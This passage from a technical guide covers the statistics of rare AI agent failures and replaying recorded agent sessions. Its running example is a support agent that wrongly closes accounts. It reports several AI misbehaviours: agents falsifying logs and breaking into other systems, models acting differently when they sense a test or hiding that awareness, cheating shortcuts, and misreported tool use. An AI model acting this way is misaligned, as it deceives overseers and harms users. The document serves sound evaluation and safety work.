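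The same formula shows which failure rates a series of clean runs rules out. If $n$ runs contain no failure, the rule of three excludes any rate above about $3/n$, because such a rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After 300 clean runs, the upper limit is 1%. After 20, the rule gives 15% and the exact calculation gives 14%, so an engineer with 20 good answers can rule out a failure rate of one in five but not one in ten.

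Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to safety tests and recommends that companies publish the upper limit instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful output. If none of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used test set, produces harmful output, the limit is 0.57%, or one in 174. The strength of this evidence depends on which rates are being compared. It favours a rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14, but 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 by a factor of only 1.3.

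### Sampling from the saved state of a case

An investigator with a saved state from a failed session can use far fewer runs. Very few fresh runs reach the situation in which the agent went wrong, but a state saved just before the closure already contains it. Suppose the investigator restores that state in isolation, and the closure follows in 4% of new samples. Then 74 samples give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while fresh runs would require about 200 times as many.

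Say the company draws 300 samples and the agent tries to close the account in 12 of them. The observed rate is 4%, but a somewhat higher or lower true rate could also have produced 12 failures. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a plausible range:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of samples, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 2.3% to 6.9%. Even the lower end is more than 100 times the average rate of 1 in 5,000, so something in this state makes closure far more likely than in an average session, though the interval doesn't identify what. The original failure shouldn't be counted among the 12, because it is the reason the company picked this state.

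The simpler formula many people would use, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly when there are few failures. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many observations follow a bell curve. For one failure in 300 runs, it gives a range from −0.3% to 1.0%. For no failures, it gives a range of zero width, as if the investigator had proved that the failure can't happen. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

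Now suppose that none of the 300 samples ends in a closure, so the upper limit is about 1%. This is strong evidence against a 4% risk at this state, which would produce no closures in 300 samples only about five times in a million. It is very weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 5,000, which would produce the same result 94% of the time. The trace and the accounts database still confirm that the agent made the original closure. That closure may have been an unlikely outcome from a fairly safe state, or the copy may lack something that mattered.

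The rate also depends on which step of the run the investigator samples from. If the agent has already written that it will close the account, nearly every sample will end in a closure. A figure of 4% therefore means little unless the company also reports the exact step.

### Why ordinary traffic has a different rate

The agent failed in 12 of 300 samples, but this 4% rate applies only to the state the company sampled from, not to sessions in general. The company chose that state because it had led to a failure, and few sessions ever reach one like it. The overall rate is an average of the risks at all the states that sessions reach, weighted by how often they reach them. If all 40 account closures came from states with a 4% risk, then about 1,000 of the 200,000 sessions must have reached such a state, since 4% of 1,000 is 40. The risk in the other 199,000 was close to zero.

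Resampling only the failed sessions overestimates the average risk even for those 1,000. Suppose half of them had a 1% risk and half had a 7% risk, for an average of 4%. The company should expect five closures from the first half and 35 from the second. If it then resampled all 40 failed sessions, most would come from the riskier half, and it would measure a risk of about 6%.

To estimate the ordinary rate, investigators must choose states without regard to what happened next. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They picked user messages at random from ChatGPT conversations, deleted everything that followed, and had a newer model write the next response. They used the share of bad responses to forecast how often the newer model would misbehave in public use.

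They compared these forecasts with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, a set of prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The tests built from past failures predicted it 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Such tests may still be useful for finding out how a model behaves under pressure, but they don't reliably predict what most users will encounter.

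Forecasts from a random sample can still be inaccurate. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast was for cases where the model used the browser as a calculator but presented this as a web search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test and live environments. They also note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of 1 million.

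### Samples that resemble one another

The formulas above treat samples as independent. That is reasonable for samples from one saved state if the question is only about that state, but not when a company wants to generalise from a few cases to others like them. If the company draws 30 samples from each of ten cases, the samples from each case share a customer, a memory and a history, so they tend to agree with one another. The 300 samples are therefore less informative than samples from 300 different cases.

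The design effect measures the loss. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's 1965 work on surveys and gives this approximation:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of samples per case and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between cases. It is 0 if every case has the same risk of failure, and 1 if some cases always fail and the rest never do. With 30 samples per case and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.9, so the 300 samples give about as much information as 77 independent ones.

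Even a correlation of 0.1 means that risk varies widely between cases. If the average risk is 4%, the risks of individual cases have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so several cases might almost never fail again while another fails one time in seven. If the effective sample size is 77 instead of 300, the interval around 4% widens to roughly 1.4% to 11%, and the upper limit after a series with no failures rises from 1% to nearly 4%. Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the usual formulas is only a first approximation, and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets each case have its own risk.

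Extra samples from the same ten cases soon add little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that the samples from one case can never be worth more than $1/\rho$ independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between samples from the same case. If that correlation is 0.1, a million samples from ten cases would be worth at most 100 independent ones. The company would do better to spread its 300 samples over all 40 cases, which would make them worth about 180.

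Real correlations can be much higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026) put each prompt to language models about 20 times. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, which made 2,400 answers equivalent to 407 independent ones. In the classification paper, ten ratings of the same item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark, so a company gains little by having its classifier grade a doubtful session ten times.

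Investigators rarely know the correlation beforehand, and ten cases are too few to estimate it well. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that with two to ten groups, even the standard corrections for clustering give margins of error that are too small.

A company should also report exactly what it counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that for 4 of 328 prompts the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had drawn five responses per prompt. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced at least one bad response, but not the share of responses that were bad, which matters because users receive individual responses.

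### When to stop

The count of failures can mislead if an engineer uses the results to decide when to stop. An engineer who hopes that a fault is gone might run batches of 20 until one has no failures. If the true failure rate is 4%, a single batch has no failures 44% of the time, and at least one of three batches has none 83% of the time. An engineer who hopes to show that the fault is serious might instead stop at the first failure and report one failure in that number of runs. With the same true rate, the rates reported this way average about 13%.

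The simplest remedy is to write down the starting state, the number of samples and the case definition before the first run, and then report every run, including any abandoned batches. The custody log is a convenient place for this.

Fixing the number of runs in advance can be wasteful when failures appear early. However, *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals and p-values lose their guarantees if someone recalculates them after every run and stops once the result looks convincing. Each extra check is another chance to mistake a random streak for a real result. Statisticians have developed tests that remain valid however often someone checks the results. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes these tests as bets against a hypothesis, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

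Suppose the company wants to test the hypothesis that the risk from a saved state is at most 1%, and suspects that it is nearer 4%. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each failure multiplies the stake by 4 (4% divided by 1%), and each clean run multiplies it by about 0.97 (96% divided by 99%). If the risk really is 1%, the stake stays the same on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The company can therefore check after every run and reject the hypothesis as soon as the stake reaches 20. Three failures in the first 40 runs would be enough. If the budget runs out first, the company hasn't shown whether the risk is above or below 1%.

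### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

For a failure that happens once in a million runs, direct sampling is usually too expensive, and there may be no failed session to start from. A company can at least choose carefully which prompts to run again. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) bases this choice on the results of a short first pass and similarities between prompts, but the method still depends on a failure turning up.

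In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures from a test in which none occurred. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. Two queries may each get a good answer in a single try, even if their elicitation probabilities are one in a billion and one in a thousand. If the behaviour is a specific sentence, a researcher can calculate its probability without sampling, by feeding the sentence to the model after the query and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

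Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The more queries users send, the higher the top value is likely to be, and Jones and colleagues found that it rises in a regular way. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which increases with $p$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict record floods, suggests that the highest scores from many distributions will behave like the tail of a Gumbel distribution. In that tail, the share of queries scoring above $\psi$, written $S(\psi)$, follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

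$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. The top score to expect among $n$ queries is the $\psi$ at which $S(\psi) = 1/n$.

This invented example shows the arithmetic with two points instead of ten. In a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is $10^{-6}$ and the highest is $10^{-4}$, so going from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% divides the exponent by 1.5. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase in queries divides the exponent by 1.5 again. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then produce the failure about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60.

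In the main test, a model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and the researchers calculated how likely each query was to make four Claude models produce a particular harmful sentence. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they used the Gumbel method to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, then compared the forecast with the true value. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the scores. The Gumbel method underestimated the true value in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Its errors are small enough for deciding whether a risk deserves attention, but too large for stating a failure rate.

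In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 real answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, but these failures were much more common, since 100 samples can't measure a risk far below 1%. The researchers also tried multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. The Gumbel method had less than half the error of the simpler method on single questions, but the two were about equally good on averages over sets of ten.

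Jones and colleagues assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, and they did not test what happens when attackers adapt or a new feature attracts different users. A forecast from ten scores can also change a good deal with the choice of test set, and they extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. Forecasting is harder for agents because the reasoning and tool calls that lead to an action vary between runs. The text of a command to close an account is predictable, so its probability is easy to calculate at a given point in a run, but that calculation covers only one of the paths the agent could take to get there.

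### Importance sampling and related methods

Another approach is to make the failure more common on purpose and then correct for having done so, which statisticians call importance sampling. The investigator samples from an altered version of the model that fails often. Each failure then counts only as much as the original model's probability of writing that exact text, divided by the altered model's:

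$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here $k$ is the number of samples, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if answer $x_i$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, add a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse. They tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, and their estimates generally matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly change the risk. For one request to the model Phi-4, a paraphrase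 raised the estimate from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An investigator who retypes a customer's message from memory may therefore be measuring a different risk.

The method can give a wrong estimate without any obvious sign if the altered model rarely produces one of the original's types of failure. Suppose the support agent sometimes closes accounts after misreading a note and sometimes after misreading a date, but the altered version nearly always misreads the note. Most batches will contain no date errors, so their estimates will be too low. Occasionally a batch will contain a date error with a huge weight, and its estimate will be far too high. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They train the altered model by changing its weights, and restrain the training when a few samples begin to dominate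 the estimate.

Yang and colleagues checked their method on more than 300 events whose true rates they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. In the settings that were easiest to verify, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting training. But they tested only two models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, both tiny by current standards. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, about one estimate in 20 was typically wrong by a factor of 16 or more.

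Some methods don't need an altered model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from a finished text and makes a long series of small edits, accepting or rejecting each one to gradually explore unusual outputs. Yang and colleagues tried this on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000 and found no examples.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) let the original model write many answers at once and pause at intervals. At each pause, they copy unfinished answers that seem headed for a failure, drop some of the others, and adjust the answers' weights so that the total probability stays the same. For a toxic story that the model wrote about once in 80,000 attempts, the best version of the method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. When they judged unfinished answers only by how toxic the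 text already was, the method did worse than direct sampling.

The weighted ensemble had a larger advantage when Liu and colleagues broadened their definition of a failure after sampling had finished. Its estimates were off by between 1% and 14%, while two methods that had targeted the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low. This is useful because investigators often revise a case definition after reading the first cases.

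Most of these methods require access to the model's weights or internal activations, which customers of a hosted model don't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and answers. It scores the answers by severity, keeps the prompts that gave the worst ones, varies those prompts slightly, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, the method estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long answers. However, it builds the prompts from random numbers and another model's vocabulary, and the paper states that its results are not estimates of how often users will see the behaviour. The method also works only for failures that vary in severity, such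 as excessive length, and not for those that either happen or don't, such as an attempt to close an account.

Other researchers sample inputs unevenly. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that failures are concentrated in certain inputs, so its method samples those more often, includes some ordinary inputs as a safeguard, and corrects the result for the uneven sampling. This kind of search can also miss the dangerous inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that its search often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so the estimate falls to zero.

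### When a forecast cannot replace an observed case

Only the trace and the accounts database, not a forecast, can establish that the agent closed a particular customer's account. Showing that a failure is possible isn't very informative, because a language model gives almost any text a probability above zero. A useful forecast must estimate how often the failure will happen, and it covers only the conditions included in the test.

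If the support company had forecast one wrongful closure in a million sessions and then found 40 in 200,000, it should trust the count over the forecast. The real sessions probably contained something the test lacked, such as a misleading note in memory or a tool error. If the company had instead forecast one in 1,000, it should expect about 200 cases. An empty line list would then be harder to interpret, because the forecast might be wrong or the classifier might be missing cases. The company can check the classifier first by reading a sample of the sessions in which the agent closed an account.

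## Replaying a recorded run in isolation

The support company's 300 samples all started from a state saved just before the agent closed an account. To return to that state, investigators have to rerun the harness without affecting real accounts and check that the copy matches the original run closely enough for the results to be meaningful. Software engineers already have a method for rerunning programs safely, called record and replay, which they use for faults that appear only occasionally.

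### Record and replay in ordinary software

A program on a modern processor mostly does the same thing if it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugging tool built on this fact. The tool, which began at Mozilla, logs everything that enters the program from outside.

In rr, the boundary lies between the program and the operating system. During recording, rr logs the result of every request the program makes to the system, such as a request to read a file. It also logs the timing of interruptions, because an interruption at a different moment can change what the program does next. During replay, rr stops the program at each request, skips the request, and writes the logged result into the program's memory. The program receives the same data without reading the file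 again.

rr makes a program less than twice as slow on important workloads, including Firefox's own tests. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) notes that rr is slower with programs that do many things in parallel, and that its logs can be large. rr's engineers also have to describe how each kind of system request can change the program's memory, and they have to keep adding descriptions because hardware devices can define their own requests.

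The same steps work for an agent if the boundary goes around the harness. The log has to include the customer's messages, the memory notes, the tool results, the time and any random numbers the harness used. Investigators restore the harness version, settings and memory from the start of the session, then run the harness again. Whenever the harness requests something from outside the boundary, the replay software supplies the logged value. When the harness sends the command to close the account, the software returns the recorded confirmation, and nothing reaches the accounts database.

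A hosted model is much less predictable than a processor, partly because of the rounding differences described earlier. Replay software therefore treats the model as external to the system being replayed and logs its outputs along with the tool results. Investigators can later call the model again during a replay when they want new outputs.

O'Callahan and colleagues assume that the recorded program won't try to subvert the recording or replay. This is risky for an agent, given that OpenAI's agents falsified log entries and broke into another company's systems. Replay software controls which answers the harness receives, but a separate sandbox (a closed environment without access to real systems) should prevent anything else from getting out.

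### Full replay and cut points

A full replay, in which no model runs, is a good test of whether the record is coherent. The harness rebuilds each request to the model, and investigators can compare the rebuilt requests with the recorded ones. If the trace lacks a tool result, or someone has since changed how the harness shortens long conversations, the requests will stop matching. A full replay can't show how often the model would close the account, though, because it produces no new model outputs.

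Investigators replay the recorded run up to a cut point, then let the model continue live. In Chronicle, a tool built by Chawla and Koul, developers mark each place where the harness calls the model, calls a tool or decides what to do next. Each time a run passes one of these places, Chronicle saves the input and output in an "envelope" that nobody can alter, along with details such as the model version and sampling settings. It labels each envelope by name and order, so the third call to the agent's model is agent[3].

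Chawla and Koul use cut points mainly to test repairs to the code around the model. In one of their six recorded failures, a customer asked for a trade worth about $1,000, but the tool sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The test reuses the model's recorded first output, then runs the order tool live. The original tool makes the same bad trade, while a repaired tool with a limit on trade value blocks it. The other failures include a refund based on an order number, an email to too many people and the deletion of a production file.

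For all six failures, the original code failed the cut-point test, while the repaired code and a version with a harmless change passed. Chawla and Koul compared this with a common test that replaces every call with its recorded result. All three versions failed that test because it returned the old, unsafe result each time instead of running the tool's new code. They also made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools, such as changing a "greater than" sign to "greater than or equal to". The cut-point tests caught 51 of them and the fully recorded tests caught none. Of the 141 the cut-point tests missed, 110 made no difference that any test based on those recordings could detect. The other 31 changed details such as a status label but still blocked the unsafe action.

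Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, repairs and tests together, so the results show only that the mechanism works. They also used simulated models. A cut-point test with a live model would have to be run many times, like any other test that samples a model's output.

Chronicle stops with an error if the new run calls a recorded step more or fewer times than the original did, but it doesn't detect when the same calls happen in a different order. It also doesn't capture tool calls that run in parallel. If a developer forgets to mark a call, Chronicle runs it live, so an unmarked payment call could send real money during a replay. Chawla and Koul recommend a sandbox for any live tool that can do damage.

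Recording added only about 23 microseconds to each call, while a call to a small model on a laptop took about three seconds. But few companies have software ready for the replay. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* reports that current testing frameworks give limited support for replaying, or even logging, the random parts of an agent's run.

### Tool results after the cut

Once the model is live, the recorded tool results may stop being useful almost immediately. Suppose the support agent closed the account at step nine in the recorded run. In a new sample, it might look up the customer's payment history first. The trace has no response to that request, and returning the recorded confirmation that the account was closed would make no sense.

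In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how quickly this happens with agents that repair software. For each task, Gonuguntla recorded a run, returned to a point 30% or 70% of the way through, and let either the same model or a different one continue. Gonuguntla restored that point by repeating the recorded commands in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software environment. Of the 11,702 repeated commands, 99.99% ended with the same return code, a number that indicates success or a type of error. This is good evidence that the environments matched, though two commands can return the same code and print different text.

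When a different model took over early, its first action differed from the recorded one about three times in four. Only 3% to 8% of the recorded steps came before the first difference and so remained valid. An investigator who replaces a retired model with its successor should expect something similar. Even the same model often departed from its recorded run at temperature 0. After an early restart, 74% of the recorded steps remained valid for a 14-billion-parameter model and 27% for a 4-billion-parameter one. The two models also stored their weights in different formats, so size may not explain the gap.

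The live part of a replay therefore needs tools that can answer new requests. For its own systems, the support company can restore a private copy of the accounts database from just before the cut. Outside services are harder because the company can't copy them. Williams and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4, write the responses such tools might have returned. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which employees of OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex.

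At first, the invented responses were easy to spot. A second copy of GPT-5.4, shown a real ending and a simulated one, mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Williams and colleagues then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The second copy's error rate rose to 49.5%, almost the same as guessing. This is a large improvement, but a model may overlook oddities in text from another copy of itself, and the researchers had refined the simulator's instructions over several rounds. A restored database is still safer for specific data such as a customer's account.

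### The AppWorld study

A replay can run without an error and still differ from the original. Liu and Lu (2026) examined this in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, using AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps for testing agents. They replayed all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 runs by a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The agents had worked by writing short programs, which Liu and Lu ran again in a fresh copy of AppWorld without using a model. Each attempt ran in a container with no network connection, read-only inputs and a two-minute time limit.

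Liu and Lu replayed every run under two sets of conditions. The first used the settings declared for the original runs, including a seed of 123 for the random-number generator. The second also reset the generator to 123 before each step. They replayed each run twice under each set, for a total of 284 attempts. They accepted a replay only if both attempts matched the archive in all printed output, in twelve files of database changes and in the verdict of AppWorld's own tests.

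They accepted 42 of the 71 runs under the declared settings and 68 with the resets. Most of this gap of 26 disappears when the printed output no longer has to match, so the gap is weaker evidence than it appears that the declared settings failed to reproduce many of the original runs.

| What had to match | Accepted with declared settings | Accepted with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test verdict | 42 | 68 |
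| Database changes and test verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Test verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Login tokens caused most of the difference. When an agent logs in, an AppWorld app issues a token, a string of characters that the agent sends with later requests. The token includes an expiry time that the app picks at random, so a different random number changes the printed text. Under the declared settings, 25 runs failed the full check because the token text differed. Liu and Lu let those replays continue, and 24 matched the archive in both database changes and verdict. The other was too slow to finish under either set of conditions. Among runs with at least two logins, the full check accepted 1 of 30 under the declared settings and 27 of 30 with the resets. All 41 runs with fewer logins passed under both conditions.

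With the resets, two runs had failed only because Python worded an error message differently. Dropping the printed output from the comparison therefore raised the two totals to 66 and 70. The remaining gap of four came from runs whose printed output matched under the declared settings but whose database changes did not. Liu and Lu checked whether the files recorded the same changes in a different form, but found real differences in the phone app's data, including user records and text messages. The verdict stayed the same because AppWorld's tests check what the task required and ignore most other data.

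Printed text could still matter with a live agent, which reads the text and might respond to it. These replays executed fixed programs, which couldn't react to a different token. The resets aren't a general remedy. Their success suggests that the original software did something similar, but Liu and Lu don't claim to know what it did.

Running the check can also spoil the comparison. When Liu and Lu exported the database changes after running AppWorld's tests, the number of accepted runs fell from 42 to 35 and from 68 to 58, because the tests had made the export tool read from a different database. Exporting from the original database fixed all ten affected runs in the reset condition. An investigator should copy the final state before running any grader.

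### State that the checks missed

One run in the study had 65 steps and 20 logins. Its replay passed the full check under both sets of conditions, and the rows in the two final databases matched. Liu and Lu then added a command that requested a password reset code for the same email address. Both replays reported success and printed the same response, but stored different codes because their random-number generators had reached different points in the series, which no check had covered. The difference disappeared when the researchers set both generators to the same point before the command.

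This difference was harmless because either code would have worked. A second experiment on the same run showed a more serious difference. All 20 logins had produced the same token with the resets, but 20 different tokens with the declared settings. Comparing the printed output missed this because the run printed only the first token. Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out with the latest token and then used the first one to read data and add a playlist.

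Under the declared settings, the first token still worked, and the app added the playlist. With the resets, the first and latest tokens were the same string, so logging out had cancelled it, and the app refused both requests. The program kept its list of cancelled tokens in memory, so comparing databases couldn't reveal it. The researchers confirmed the explanation by changing the tokens. The app refused the requests in both replays when the tokens were the same and accepted them in both when the tokens were different, although only one of the two planned repetitions of the latter test finished.

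No agent chose these extra commands, and Liu and Lu selected the run because it was informative, so the study can't show how often hidden state matters. They found no discrepancies in 12 runs from another benchmark, where most calls dealt with files. The same problem could also occur in the support case. Suppose the harness keeps a "customer verified" flag only in memory, and the agent can't close an account without it. A replay restored from the database would lack the flag, so the agent would ask for identification and leave the account open. The company could draw 300 samples without seeing the failure and wrongly conclude that the state was safe.

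### Stating what matched

Restoring the same saved state several times and comparing the results isn't enough to catch such problems, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) show in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They saved 24 states in a test environment whose tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time, with a fixed program in place of the model. They restored each state five times with the same seed, and the five copies always agreed with one another. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one.

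The saved states left out the random-number generator's position, so all five copies had the same error. Their hashes were identical, but the hashes covered only the saved data. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, every copy matched the original. The final grade was the same throughout, so comparing grades alone would not have revealed the problem.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend that researchers publish a measured rate of agreement between the restored run and the original, which they call a replay certificate. They examined several existing methods for restarting agents partway through a run and found no such rate reported for any of them. The certificate has to suit the researcher's question. A replay meant to follow the original run exactly must match it step by step, while one used to estimate a failure rate only has to produce each outcome as often as the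 original system would.

For the second kind of comparison, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer again from points in its own past conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the replay environment. This difference accounted for most of the error in their worst forecast, which was too low by a factor of 21. With a perfect environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was that the sampling system differed from the live one, and have since corrected it.

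The support company can do the same with ordinary sessions. If the live agent offers a later due date to 80% of customers who ask for one, replays of a random sample of those sessions should produce about the same figure. With 300 sessions replayed once each, the margin of error is about five percentage points. A large difference would show that something is wrong with the replay, but a match doesn't guarantee that a rare failure will occur at the right rate.

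Saying that the company "reproduced the session" is therefore too vague. A useful note might read: "We restored the session to just before step nine. All eight earlier requests and the customer's account record matched the trace exactly. We did not save the random-number generator's position, and we do not know whether the vendor has changed the model." If the failure does not recur, another investigator can then see which differences might explain why.

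### When the model recognises a replay

A replay can also give a false result because the model treats it as a test. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. A customer named "Test User" or a tool that answers every request instantly could reveal the replay. The model might then behave better than it would with a real customer. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model might also behave worse if it infers that its actions have no consequences.

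Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real session, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. The style of the model that had written a transcript also affected the answers, even after the researchers replaced up to nine of the last messages. An investigator who continues an old session with a newer model will therefore leave traces of the old model in the context.

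Starting from a real session helps considerably. Williams and colleagues compared real ChatGPT conversations with simulated ones, which they made by resampling the response to a real message. They also included standard tests of scheming (secretly working against the developer's wishes) and reward hacking (cheating to get a better score). GPT-5.2 wrote the responses in every group. A separate copy of the model judged whether each transcript came from a test, and a monitor searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a safety test.

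| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions a safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Simulated from real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% |

The real and simulated groups each contained at least 224,000 examples, so these rates are fairly precise. The judge seems to have relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. But the model wrote only one new response in each of these chats. An agent that continues for twenty steps with simulated tools has many more chances to come across something artificial.

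Researchers without access to private conversations can start with public ones. OpenAI suggests WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Forecasts from 100,000 of these chats were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The support company doesn't need WildChat because it has its own sessions.

Because those sessions are real, the customers' requests won't look unusual. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between a model suspecting a test because of the task and suspecting one because of the environment. A request that looks like a test will also look like one in real use, so the test still represents real use reasonably well. Signs of a test in the environment are a bigger problem because they exist only in the replay.

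It's less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and the studies summarised in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) conflict. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that writing about being tested had little effect on open-weight reasoning models' answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one such model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being evaluated made models less likely to take covert actions.

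The newest models may be more sensitive to being told that they are in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a programming environment that tempts models to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment.

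cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports related figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during its audits and scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that treating the situation as a test seemed to have influenced a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic doesn't report whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

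Suppose recognition cut the failure rate in the support case to a fifth, an effect as large as the one in Fable 5.2. A state with a real risk of 4% would then show a risk of 0.8%. The company should expect two or three closures in 300 samples instead of 12, and the chance of seeing none would be 9%, compared with about five in a million without recognition.

Investigators can search the model's reasoning for remarks about tests, but finding none is weak evidence that the model didn't suspect one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained not to mention tests in its reasoning. The model could still infer from the prompt that it was being tested almost as well as before the training. A better check is to give a separate copy of the model a mixture of real sessions and replays and ask it which are tests. If it can tell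 them apart, its reasons may show how to make the replays more realistic.

### A protocol for the support case

The first confirmed case on the company's line list occurred at 10:12 on 3 June, in version 4.1 of the agent. If the company saved enough of that session, it could replay it as follows.

1. **Make an isolated copy.** Install version 4.1 in a sandbox with no access to real accounts, email or payments. If the vendor hosts the model, allow a connection to the model and nothing else.
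2. **Fix the clock and memory.** Set the clock to the original time and load the customer's memory notes as they were then. Discard anything the agent writes to memory after each sample. Restore the random-number position, or record that nobody saved it.
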